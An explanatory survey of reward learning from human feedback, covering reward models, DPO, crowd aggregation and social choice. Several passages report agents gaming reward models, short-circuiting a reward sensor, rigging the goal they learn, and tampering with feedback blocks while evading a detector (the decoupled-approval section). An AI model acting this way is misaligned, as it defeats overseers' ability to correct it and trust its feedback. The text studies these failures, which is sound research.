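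The assumption that judging is easier than doing fails for yes-or-no questions. If the robot reports that the floor is safe for a baby, checking the report takes the same inspection as making it. Leike and colleagues suggest also asking for an explanation, since an explanation is typically easier to evaluate than to produce. For tasks too complex to judge unaided, they propose that an agent trained in the same way help the user evaluate the next agent. For instance, one robot could photograph the space under every sofa to help viewers judge another robot.

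A separate reward model helps a developer find faults. If a cleaning robot leaves toys on the floor, the developer can run the reward model on recordings of tidy and untidy rooms. If the tidy rooms score higher, the policy is probably at fault, and if they don't, the reward model is. This test only shows how the reward model scores those examples. The model is usually a neural network, so the developer can't simply read the goal from its weights.

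In principle, the developer can also keep the reward model and use it with a more capable agent. But Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy warn in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix people's goals with their beliefs about how to reach them. Viewers may give the robot high scores for driving into the hallway because the toy box is there. If the family moves the box to the bedroom, a new robot trained on the old reward model will still be rewarded for driving into the hallway.

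The reward model also depends on the policy whose behaviour it was trained on, and its scores for anything new are guesses, as the endless Pong rallies showed. Willison (2024) quotes Andrej Karpathy's similar point that developers cannot run RLHF on a language model for long before it learns to game the reward model. Pairing a stronger agent with an old reward model can therefore make the results worse.

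### Direct preference optimisation

Some developers drop the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a language model directly on the judges' comparisons. Knox, who co-invented TAMER, lists DPO beside RLHF in his lecture slides as a method of learning from preferences.

DPO starts from the objective that RLHF commonly uses for language models, which is to maximise the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. For one prompt, let π₀(y) be the original model's probability of giving answer y, r(y) the reward, and β the strength of the penalty. The best policy is then

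π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term with Z, which is the same for both answers, cancels. The remaining expression contains only the policy and the original model. The developer can put this expression into the usual loss for comparisons and adjust the policy directly, without fitting a reward model.

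Suppose the original model gives answers A and B equally often, and seven of ten judges prefer A. The reward gap between the answers is about 0.85. The fitted policy gives A 70% of the time with β at 1, and about 84% of the time with β at 0.5. RLHF would reach the same policy if the reward model were fitted perfectly and the policy optimised perfectly.

In practice, standard DPO learns only from answers that the judges have compared, whereas in RLHF the policy writes new answers and the reward model scores them. DPO therefore avoids a search for new answers that a faulty reward model overrates, but it gets no guidance on answers outside its data. The formula still defines a reward, but that reward changes whenever the policy does, so the developer can no longer test whether the goal or the policy is at fault. DPO also does not help if the comparisons themselves are wrong.

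### Rewards that arrive corrupted

A protected program can compute the wrong reward from bad inputs. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, treat software bugs, broken sensors, deceived supervisors and hijacked channels as one problem. In one of their examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward. They write the observed reward in state s as

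R̂(s) = Cₛ(Ṙ(s))

where Ṙ is the true reward and Cₛ is the corruption in that state. In the shower, Cₛ turns every true reward into 1. Random noise averages out if the robot returns often enough, but the shower gives the same false reading every time.

No agent can solve this problem without some assumption about the corruption. For every possible world there is a mirror world in which each true reward r, on a scale from 0 to 1, becomes 1 − r, but the corruption makes the observed rewards the same in both. The robot therefore cannot tell from its rewards whether the shower or baking cakes is the corrupt source. If an agent's behaviour earns a true reward of 80 over 100 steps in one world, it earns 20 in the other. Everitt and colleagues use this to prove that any policy's worst-case regret, the true reward it loses compared with the best policy, is at least half that of the worst policy.

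Making the agent suspicious of its observed reward doesn't help much. Everitt and colleagues analysed an agent that treats observed reward only as evidence and tries to maximise the true reward. They constructed problems with at most two corrupt states where this agent still does almost as badly as possible. This happens because an ordinary agent learns about the reward in a state only by visiting it, so it has no other evidence to contradict a corrupt reward.

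They therefore propose letting the agent learn about one state while it is in another. If at most q states give corrupt reports, and the agent can get reports about the shower from more than 2q states, most of the reports must be right. For example, if three rooms are faulty, reports from seven different rooms are enough.

This majority vote counts viewpoints, so fifty people watching through one broken camera count as one vote. The proof also requires all the uncorrupted reports to agree, which suits sensors better than people. Everitt and colleagues say that human misjudgements probably require different assumptions.

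### Agents that influence the goal they learn

When an agent learns its goal while acting, it may be able to affect which goal it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts the answer as a goal. The child gets a reward of 10 with the banker goal, which is easier to achieve, and 1 with the doctor goal. If the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father doctor, the child maximises reward by asking the mother. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable, meaning the agent's choices shift the goal it can expect to learn.

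Suppose that asking the mother also loses the child 1 point, whichever goal the child ends up with. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than 1, even though asking the father would have been better whether the child's goal was to be a banker or a doctor. A robot that could choose which viewers rate it would have a similar reason to pick the lenient ones.

A process is uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on facts that the agent cannot change. If the parents always agree, for example, asking either of them just reveals the answer. A process is unriggable, which is a weaker condition, if the agent cannot shift the expected goal, but the agent can still exploit such a process. Suppose a chess program has to win with whichever colour a coin toss assigns to it, but can swap the goals for the two colours beforehand. Each goal still has a probability of one half after the swap, but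 the program will choose to swap because it is then rewarded for losing, which is much easier.

Armstrong and colleagues ran the career example on a 4-by-3 grid. In one version, both parents would say doctor, but the agent gave the two careers equal weight until it asked. It learned to collect the banker's money without asking. This was worth 4.9 by the agent's own calculation but −0.1 under the doctor's goal. The researchers built the task to produce this behaviour, so the result shows that the problem can occur but not how often it would.

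The proposed remedy is to define the goal by what the parents would have said if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. This is like telling an agent to follow the instructions someone would have put in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can write its own message, but doing so gives it no information about what the envelope would have contained.

 

Reward modelling relies on people correcting the learning process while it runs. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process people can modify in this way is almost certainly riggable.

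### Decoupled approval

Uesato and colleagues found a way to keep collecting feedback during training while removing one incentive for the agent to influence it. At each step, the program draws two actions independently from the same policy. The agent carries out one, and the judge rates the other, called the query. The program then updates the policy using that rating.

Suppose the tidying robot can either tidy, which the viewers would honestly rate 1, or switch on party lights, which they would honestly rate 0. The lights put the viewers in such a good mood that they add 10 to any rating they give at that moment. (The numbers come from Uesato and colleagues.) If the policy chooses each action half the time, the following four cases are equally likely.

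| The robot's action | The action that viewers rate | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Tidies | Tidying | 1 |
| Tidies | Lights | 0 |
| Switches on the lights | Tidying | 11 |
| Switches on the lights | Lights | 10 |

With ordinary feedback, the action judged is always the action taken, so tidying gets 1, the lights get 10, and the robot learns to switch on the lights. Decoupled feedback also covers cases where the two actions differ, so tidying gets an average of (1 + 11)/2 = 6 and the lights get (0 + 10)/2 = 5. The mood bonus adds 5 to both averages, so the true difference of 1 remains.

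The same happens in the policy update, which is COACH's formula with the rating of the query in place of the trainer's score. Suppose a single number θ controls the policy, and a higher θ makes tidying more likely. When both actions are equally likely, a rating of d changes θ by +0.5αd if it is for tidying and by −0.5αd if it is for the lights. On average, ordinary feedback changes θ by −2.25α per step, towards the lights, while decoupled feedback changes it by +0.25α, the same as honest ratings would. With decoupled feedback, the bonus cancels only on average, so a single update can still go the wrong way, and a large bonus makes learning noisier.

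Drawing the two actions independently is not always enough. Uesato and colleagues also tried Q-learning, which estimates each action's value and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. When the lights have the higher estimate, the robot often switches them on and the program often requests ratings for them, so the lights collect more than their share of inflated ratings. The researchers corrected for this by making updates smaller for actions that the program requests ratings for more often. With the correction, 98 of 100 runs favoured the honest action more than 80% of the time, compared with 15 without it and none with ordinary feedback.

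The method was then tested in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The world stored the feedback as the distance between two blocks, so the agent could change the feedback by pushing them. In the table, "policy gradient" refers to the method that changes the policy directly, as in the example with θ.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward, looking ahead | 78% | 1.0 |
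| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward, out of the agent's reach | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the reduction in tampering came before decoupling. The approval agents had a discount rate of 0, so they had no reason to look for blocks and tampered only when they came across them. Decoupling then cut the tampering rate by about half with Q-learning and by two thirds with policy gradients. The detector had ended 98% of an earlier tampering agent's episodes, but an agent trained against it learned to move both blocks a little at a time and tampered without setting it off in 46% of episodes.

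In the experiments, a neural network trained on the true reward gave the approval instead of people, and the results average two training runs of each agent. The theory also assumes that tampering adds the same amount to a rating whatever the query. If the robot hung up a banner praising party lights, it would raise ratings of the lights but not of tidying, and the guarantee would no longer hold. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings, but suspect that the method can work under weaker assumptions.

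The main drawback for human judges is that they have to rate actions they never see carried out. They also need to know how to do the task, as TAMER's trainers do. Spontaneous reactions can't be used, because people don't react to moves the robot hasn't made.

### Human Guided Exploration

Another option is to let the crowd influence what the agent tries but not define success. *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023) does this with Human Guided Exploration (HuGE), a method for tasks in which a robot has to reach a known goal state. In *New method uses crowdsourced feedback to help train robots*, an article from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, Torne says that an agent trained on a noisy crowd reward "would take the reward function too seriously".

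HuGE repeats the following steps.

1. People see two states that the robot has reached and choose the one closer to the goal.
2. A model called the goal selector learns from these choices, using the Bradley-Terry formula, to score how close any state is.
3. The program picks a state that the robot has already reached, favouring those with high scores. The robot returns to it and explores at random from there.
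4. The policy learns from the recorded movements, without using the crowd's answers.

If three states have closeness scores of 0, 1 and 2, the program might pick them with probabilities proportional to exp(0), exp(1) and exp(2), or about 9%, 24% and 67%. It can still pick the lower-scored states in case the crowd is wrong. A setting controls how strongly the scores affect the choice, and at zero the program picks all three equally often.

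The fourth step uses hindsight relabelling. If the robot sets out for the toy box and ends up at the sofa, it has still recorded one way of reaching the sofa. The program relabels the recording with the sofa as its goal, and the policy learns to imitate it. Bad advice from the crowd sends the robot to the wrong places and wastes time, but the robot still learns correctly how to reach them.

In simulations with artificial labels, Torne and colleagues found that HuGE did better than using the same kind of comparisons to learn a reward. Large amounts of label noise slowed HuGE down, but it still found a solution. They also trained a real robot to pick up and place objects, with about 130 labels over 20 hours, and to draw, with 150 labels over 6 hours. The robot also had five demonstrations of each task to start from. These are very few labels, but the method needs a goal that someone can specify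 as a state to reach, so it would not help with a goal such as graceful driving, where the crowd's opinion is the only measure of success.

The crowd experiment used a simulated kitchen, although the MIT EECS article, unlike the paper, connects the crowd with the real robot. In the experiment, 109 non-experts in 13 countries gave 2,678 labels, working whenever they chose. Thirty labels took less than two minutes on average. The robot learned better from the crowd than from artificial labels, perhaps because people noticed progress that the simple formula behind the artificial labels did not capture. It also learned better from the crowd than from four annotators who gave 1,670 labels, but the crowd gave about 1,000 more, so the improvement could have come from more people, more labels or both.

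## Combining many judges into one reward

Judges who share a standard can disagree because some of them are mistaken about whether the robot met it. For example, a viewer might say the floor is clear because a chair leg hides the last toy. Judges can also disagree because they hold different standards, for instance if one viewer wants the robot to work fast and another wants it to work quietly. Either kind of disagreement could produce a vote of 38 to 12. The aggregation rule should recover the correct answer if the twelve are mistaken, but if they want something else, there is no correct answer, and the rule determines how much their wishes count.

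### Weighting judges by reliability

Suppose three viewers say whether the floor is clear. Their reliabilities, meaning their chances of being right, are 90%, 60% and 60%, and they make their mistakes independently. A majority vote is right when at least two of them are right, which has a probability of

0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 + 2 × (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4) + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.792

The majority is therefore right 79.2% of the time, less often than the best viewer alone. Majority voting works best when judges are equally reliable, and these viewers differ in reliability.

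A better rule gives each vote a weight equal to the log-odds of the judge's reliability p:

w = ln(p / (1 − p))

The program adds up the weights behind each answer and picks the answer with the larger total. The 90% viewer gets a weight of 2.20 and the others get 0.41 each, so the two weaker viewers cannot outvote the strong one, and the rule is right 90% of the time. No other way of weighting these three does better. In a larger crowd, six weaker viewers who agreed would outweigh the strong one. A judge who guesses at random has a weight of 0.

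The weights come from Bayes' rule. If mistakes are independent, each "clear" vote multiplies the odds that the floor is clear by p/(1 − p), and each "not clear" vote divides them by the same factor. Taking logarithms turns this into addition and subtraction. The Advise formula is the special case in which every judge is equally reliable. Bayes' rule also accounts for how common each answer is. If only 10% of clips show a clear floor, the log-odds start at −2.20, and a "clear" vote from the 90% viewer adds 2.20, which makes the two answers equally likely.

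### Estimating reliability without an answer key

Developers usually don't know each judge's reliability, but the Dawid-Skene model, which *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* dates to the late 1970s, lets them estimate it from the judges' answers alone. The model describes each judge by a confusion matrix, a table that gives the probability of each answer for each true answer. It can represent a lenient viewer who recognises every clear floor but also calls half the untidy ones clear. The model assumes judges err independently once the true answer is fixed.

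The usual fitting procedure takes the majority votes as provisional answers and estimates each judge's confusion matrix from them. It then uses the matrices to recalculate the probability of each answer, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

This works because agreement between judges contains information about their accuracy. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong. In the example, the 90% viewer agrees with each 60% viewer 58% of the time, and the two 60% viewers agree with each other 52% of the time. If a judge's edge over guessing is e = 2p − 1, judges i and j agree with probability (1 + eᵢeⱼ)/2. From the agreement rates, a developer can work out that e₁e₂ and e₁e₃ are both 0.16 and e₂e₃ is 0.04, so

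e₁² = (0.16 × 0.16) / 0.04 = 0.64

This gives e₁ = 0.8, so the first viewer is right 90% of the time, and nobody had to check the floor. The same agreement rates would fit viewers who were right 10%, 40% and 40% of the time, so the developer has to assume that most judges do better than guessing.

The estimates need a lot of data. With 100 shared clips, the agreement rate between the two weaker viewers exceeds chance by only 2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 5. With fifty judges and a five-point scale, the confusion matrices contain 1,000 separate probabilities. An alternative is to train the reward model and estimate the confusion matrices together. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* notes that this often works better, possibly because it also uses the features of the items. In the robot's case, votes on similar clips could then make up for having few votes on each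 clip.

### Errors that judges share

Adding judges reduces error only to the extent that their errors differ. Suppose viewers give the room a numerical tidiness score, each score has an error with variance 1, and the errors of any two viewers have a correlation of ρ. The average of n scores then has an error variance of

(1/n²) · (n + n(n − 1)ρ) = ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

With a correlation of 0.2, the variance for five judges is 0.2 + 0.8/5 = 0.36. Fifty judges reduce it to 0.216, but adding more can never reduce it below 0.2, which is the variance for five judges with independent errors.

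Finding judges who make different mistakes can therefore help more than adding more judges. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.1 have an error variance of 0.19, which is lower than a crowd of any size can reach with a correlation of 0.2. For the tidying robot, this could mean adding a second camera instead of more viewers for the first.

Estimating reliability can make a shared error worse. Suppose the two 60% viewers always give the same answer because they both misread the same shadows. Then e₂e₃ is 1, and the calculation above puts their reliability at 100% and the 90% viewer's at 58%. The program then follows the pair and is right 60% of the time. A simple majority vote would be just as accurate, but it wouldn't produce the false estimate that the two viewers are perfect.

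### Pooling different preferences

Reliability weights can also do harm when judges hold different standards. Suppose 60% of viewers always prefer the faster of two clips, 40% always prefer the quieter one, and the faster clip is never the quieter one. The Dawid-Skene model would take the majority's choices as correct and estimate that the other viewers are almost always wrong. Their weights would be negative, so the program would count each vote for the quieter clip as evidence for the faster one.

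Asking judges the same question twice helps distinguish carelessness from a difference in standards, since careless judges often change their answers and judges with different standards usually repeat theirs. But a judge who misreads a shadow the same way each time will also repeat their answer.

RLHF usually trains one reward model on everyone's comparisons. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects the judges' answers but is missing from the model's input "hidden context". If the developer pools the comparisons anonymously, the judge's identity is hidden context. The paper proves that a model fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula then ranks options by their Borda count, which is an option's average probability of winning against the others. Borda count was originally a voting rule that gives an option points for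 its place in each voter's ranking, and both definitions produce the same order.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a fairly simple version of the proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. When the model fits the comparisons as well as possible, each option's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. The predicted rate rises with the option's reward, so ranking by reward gives the same order as ranking by win rate. This assumes unlimited comparisons and a model that can give every option any reward.

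A high win rate doesn't imply a high average benefit. Suppose 60% of judges prefer option A to option B by 3 units, and 40% prefer B by 10. If each judge chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, the first group picks A about 95.3% of the time and the second group almost never does. The overall share for A is then 0.6 × 0.953 + 0.4 × 0.00005, or about 0.572, and the fitted reward gap is ln(0.572/0.428), or about 0.29 in favour of A. But the average benefit is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 10 = −2.2, which favours B by 2.2. (Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that judges never choose against their own preference, in which case the gap in favour of A would be 0.41.)

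The fitted gap would still be 0.29 if the minority preferred B by 100 units. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that, for linear rewards and normally distributed data, the standard fit gives more weight to judges whose choices are less predictable. It therefore gives the least weight to judges with very strong preferences, because their choices are the most predictable.

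A better method of fitting the model cannot solve this in general. A population in which everyone prefers A by 0.29 units would also choose A 57.2% of the time. If each judge answers once, the data from this population would look exactly like the data from the divided one, even though A is better on average here and B is better on average in the divided population. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a similar result for any number of options.

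Their example of the harm is a hypothetical chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on pooled preferences teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often, which slightly improves the answers for most users but leaves out information that poorer students badly need.

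Pooling is not always harmful. If judges' departures from the average are independent and follow the same reasonably ordinary distribution for every option, the pooled model ranks options by average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that giving extreme preferences less weight can be good, since catering to the people with the most extreme views could be dangerous.

### Different voting rules, different winners

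Social choice theory is the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. In the position paper *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that AI developers should use this theory to decide who gives feedback, what form it takes and how to combine it. They expect this to make systems fairer, more accurate on factual questions and more widely accepted, but they don't test these expectations.

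They illustrate the problem with 23 voters and three options, here called X, Y and Z. Four voters rank them XYZ, four XZY, nine YZX, four ZXY and two ZYX. Three well-known voting rules produce three different winners from these rankings.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second: Z has 25, Y has 24, X has 20 | Z, Y, X |
| Instant runoff | Z has the fewest first places and drops out; X then beats Y by 12 to 11 | X, Y, Z |
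| Ranked pairs | X beats Y 12–11, Y beats Z 13–10 and Z beats X 15–8; the rule ignores the narrowest win | Y, Z, X |

A reward model fitted to the same number of comparisons for every pair would rank the options by Borda count and give Z the highest reward. Some developers first reduce the votes on each pair to a single majority label. According to Halpern and colleagues, this changes the rule to Copeland's, which ranks options by the number of pairwise majorities they win. In this example, each of the three options wins one majority, so they tie.

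Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet all four of these conditions: it always produces a complete and consistent ranking, it does not simply copy one person's ranking, it respects unanimous preferences, and it ranks any two options only by how people compare those two. Most practical rules give up the last condition, so adding or removing an option can change the order of the others.

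For reward models, this means near-copies of an answer can affect the result. Suppose the 23 voters also see Z′, a paraphrase of Z, and like the two equally. Counting ties as half, Y now wins 37 of its 69 comparisons and Z wins 36.5. Y takes first place, although no voter has changed their mind, because its wins over Z are now counted twice. Language models produce many paraphrases, so the problem arises naturally. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours. In this example, Z and Z′ would each count half, and Z would win again. The drawback is that the developer has to choose a measure of how similar two answers are.

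### When the model overrules a unanimous crowd

Social choice theorists evaluate rules for combining preferences by axioms, basic properties that a reasonable rule should have. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, apply two of them to reward models. Under Pareto optimality, if every judge prefers one option to another, the preferred option must get the higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency requires the rewards to follow a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and the model can represent it.

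They prove that Bradley-Terry fitting can violate both when the reward is linear, meaning a weighted sum of an option's features. The example in the table uses three options from their proof as clips 1 to 3. In it, 60% of judges value speed and care equally, and the other 40% dislike speed twice as much as they value care.

| Clip | Speed | Care | Benefit to the 60% | Benefit to the 40% | Fitted reward |
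|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | −3 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 | −0.8 | 0.24 |

Suppose clips 1 to 3 supply nearly all the comparisons, and judges always choose the clip that benefits them more. The judges split 60 to 40 on every pair of these clips, so the best fit spaces the three rewards evenly. Clips 1 and 2 differ by one unit of speed, while clips 2 and 3 differ by one unit of speed and one of care, so the rewards can be evenly spaced only if care has zero weight. The model therefore gives clip 4 a higher reward than clip 5, even though every judge prefers clip 5.

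A model that could give each clip any reward would avoid this mistake, but it could not score new clips. Ge and colleagues show that a linear rule using only the majority's choice on each pair can satisfy pairwise majority consistency, but must sometimes violate Pareto optimality (PO). They propose a rule, Leximax Copeland subject to PO, that satisfies both axioms. It favours options that win many pairwise majorities, but only among rankings that respect every unanimous preference. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a linear reward-learning algorithm that violates the two axioms less often than Bradley-Terry fitting does on synthetic and real preference data.

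How much this matters in practice is uncertain. Unanimous preferences are rare in a large crowd, and developers often train the features along with the weights, while the linear model treats the features as fixed. However, Halpern and colleagues cite a later proof that the unanimity failure extends to richer kinds of reward model.

### How much benefit a rule can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage by average benefit. They put each person's benefit from each option on a scale from 0 to 1 and multiply it by a number β in the Bradley-Terry formula, so a higher β means more consistent choices. A method's distortion is the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit the method delivers, in the worst case over all possible populations, so a perfect method would have a distortion of 1.

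The example with options A and B fits this scale if β is 10. The 60% get 0.3 from A and nothing from B, and the 40% get nothing from A and 1 from B. The average benefit is 0.18 for A and 0.40 for B, so the ratio is 2.2 for a method that chooses A.

Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

(β/2) · (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

This is about 1.08 when β is 1 and about 5 when β is 10. More consistent judges make the worst case worse because occasional inconsistency reveals how strong a preference is. Someone who picks A 60% of the time probably has a mild preference, but someone who always picks A could have a moderate or an overwhelming one.

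Ordinary RLHF does worse than this minimum. At large β its distortion is at least about β, twice the minimum, even with no penalty for moving away from the original model. With a limit on how far the policy can move, the distortion can grow exponentially with β, and for some ways of choosing the pairs it has no upper bound.

Nash learning from human feedback reaches the minimum in both settings. It looks for a policy that no other policy would beat in a head-to-head vote, instead of giving each option a single reward. For the 23 voters, this policy picks X with probability 3/11, Y with 7/11 and Z, the winner under the Borda count, with only 1/11. The drawbacks are that the agent may behave differently each time it meets the same situation and that the developer no longer has a reward model to inspect.

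A better worst case doesn't guarantee a better result in every case. With only A and B to choose from, Nash learning always chooses A, because A wins 57.2% of the votes. The sign estimator of Aouad and colleagues also chooses A. It replaces the usual loss with one that counts only whether the model picks the same side as the judge, and it recovers the order of average benefits if people's departures from the average are symmetrical. They aren't symmetrical in this example, because the minority's preference for B is much stronger than the majority's for A. In simulations with users modelled on real people, the estimator reduced disagreement with the population's true preferences from 12% to 8%.

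An agent that knows whom it is serving can treat people differently. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) extend the bound of Gölz and colleagues to every group on a predefined list, even if the groups overlap. They tested their method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. Distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with Nash learning. The method suits a chatbot with user accounts, but it can't tailor a robot's behaviour to each of fifty people watching it in the same living room.

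### Asking for more than one comparison

Halpern and colleagues describe ways to learn more from each judge. Under certain conditions, two comparisons per judge are enough to work out what types of people the population contains and in what proportions. The time a judge takes to answer can also indicate how strongly they feel.

Numerical ratings are a more direct solution. If everyone rated the difference between A and B honestly on the same scale, the average would be −2.2 and the developer would choose B. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting a model to such ratings by least squares recovers the average benefit. But people use different scales. A judge who doubles all their ratings doubles their influence, and judges who know this may exaggerate on purpose.

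### Equal influence for each source of reward

Shelton, in *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning* (2000), gives the example of a home entertainment system that chooses television programmes. Each resident has a dial for rewarding the system. Shelton argues that a resident who gives rewards twice as large as another's should not get twice the control.

His method never adds up rewards from different people. It uses each person's rewards only to learn which policies that person prefers, and gives everyone present the same total influence. A person can divide this influence between situations. If αₛ(x) is the effort that person s spends on situation x, and vₛ(x, a) is the share of their vote there that goes to action a, the policy is

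π(x, a) = Σ αₛ(x) vₛ(x, a) / Σ αₛ(x)

The program votes on people's behalf. It looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of votes in which nobody could get a better result by changing only their own. Suppose one resident wants only comedy and another wants half comedy and half news. The program casts the second resident's whole vote for news, because this produces the even mix that resident wants. It also stores their actual preference, so if the comedy fan leaves the room, it can recalculate the votes and still show an even mix.

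In one of Shelton's two simulations, an agent could travel round a left loop or a right loop. One source rewarded only the left loop and the other only the right. Adding the rewards would have taught the agent to circle one loop forever. Shelton's method instead allocated most of each source's vote to the junction, where the sources disagreed. The agent chose a direction at random there, then completed the loop quickly. If one source was removed, the agent switched to the loop the other rewarded, without further training.

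The simulations used only a few programmed sources, so they provide little evidence about crowds. The method also requires knowing who is present and learning a separate model of each person's preferences, which would be difficult if fifty viewers gave only a few votes each. It is also designed to ignore how strongly people feel. In the example with A and B, it would choose A 60% of the time, whether the minority preferred B by 10 units or by 1,000.

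### Maximin rewards

Another approach is a maximin reward, where the developer estimates the benefit to each group and uses the lowest figure as the reward. Suppose a compromise, option C, is worth 0.25 to the 60% and 0.4 to the 40%. Options A and B each leave one group with nothing, so C has the highest maximin reward if the agent has to settle on one option. The average benefit is 0.31 for C and 0.40 for B, so choosing C over B lowers the average by 0.09 but keeps the majority from getting nothing.

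The result of a rule that protects the worst-off depends on how the developer defines the groups, and a very small group can control the outcome. It also depends on groups using the same scale, since a group that gives everything low scores will always appear to be the worst off. Halpern and colleagues point out that if each judge makes only one comparison, a population indifferent between two options looks the same as one that is bitterly and evenly split, so the developer can't tell which option the rule should prefer.

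A less extreme rule is to multiply people's benefits instead of taking the minimum. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one answer is worth 2 to everybody, and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but multiplying the values for one person from each half gives 4 for the first answer and 3 for the second, so the rule favours the answer that everyone finds acceptable.

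### Distributional reward models

A reward model can also report how much opinion varies. In the simpler of two versions by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each option, and the probability that a judge prefers a to b is

Φ( (μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A nearly even vote can then mean that two options have similar averages or that opinions of at least one of them vary widely. The model tells these apart by looking at each option's results against many others.

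The developer can use the spread to avoid controversial behaviour. If answer a has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, and answer b has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, an ordinary reward model scores a higher. A cautious developer might instead rank b higher by comparing the 1st percentiles, which are about −2.7 for a and 0.5 for b.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a public set of comparisons between chatbot answers. Judges had chosen the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half, but the data given to the reward models didn't show which criterion the judges had used. The researchers then collected jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and measured how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

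| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, trained on helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, trained on harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, trained on both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, using the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, using the lowest 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributional rows show the version that predicts a probability for each of several fixed reward levels. Its mean did worse than the ordinary model, so all of its improvement comes from using the spread cautiously. The experiment tested only reward models, not chatbots trained on them, and the disagreement came from two sets of instructions rather than from people with different values.

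A distributional model can detect disagreement but can't identify the cause, because careless judging and real differences of opinion both increase the spread. A cautious reward therefore penalises answers that are hard to judge as well as answers that offend someone. It can also penalise something valuable to a minority, such as information about the Pell Grant, if other people would rather not see it.

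### The bridging rule of Community Notes

Community Notes is a system on the social network X in which users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The system shows a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the formula at its core, which predicts the rating that user u gives to note n:

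r_un = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

The number μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i_u is how generous this user is compared with others. The factors f_u and f_n represent the viewpoints of the user and the note, so their product is positive when the two match and negative when they clash. The program learns all of these from past ratings. The note's intercept, i_n, measures how helpful people find the note after allowing for viewpoint, and the system uses it as the note's score.

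Suppose ratings run from 0 to 1, μ is 0.4, all users are equally generous, and 80% of them have a viewpoint of +1 and 20% have −1. Everyone in the larger group rates the first note 1, and everyone in the smaller group rates it 0. Both groups rate the second note 0.7. The first note has the higher average rating, 0.8 to 0.7. But the formula fits its ratings with a factor of 0.5 and an intercept of only 0.1, while the second note has a factor of 0 and an intercept of 0.3. The second note therefore wins on intercept, regardless of the larger group's size.

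Li and colleagues, three of whom work on Community Notes at X, propose using this score to train language models to write notes. They call the idea reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how different types of users would rate a new note, the program would calculate the expected intercept from these predictions, and the language model would learn to maximise it. Human raters would still decide which notes appear. (In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026), the same name refers to a different method, which learns from citations and has no bridging rule.)

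The proposal is a research agenda, and Li and colleagues acknowledge its risks. A model that maximises the intercept could settle on a bland style that offends nobody, so they suggest also rewarding notes that try new styles or approaches. The model might also learn to write notes that are persuasive but wrong, and a large volume of generated notes could overwhelm the raters.

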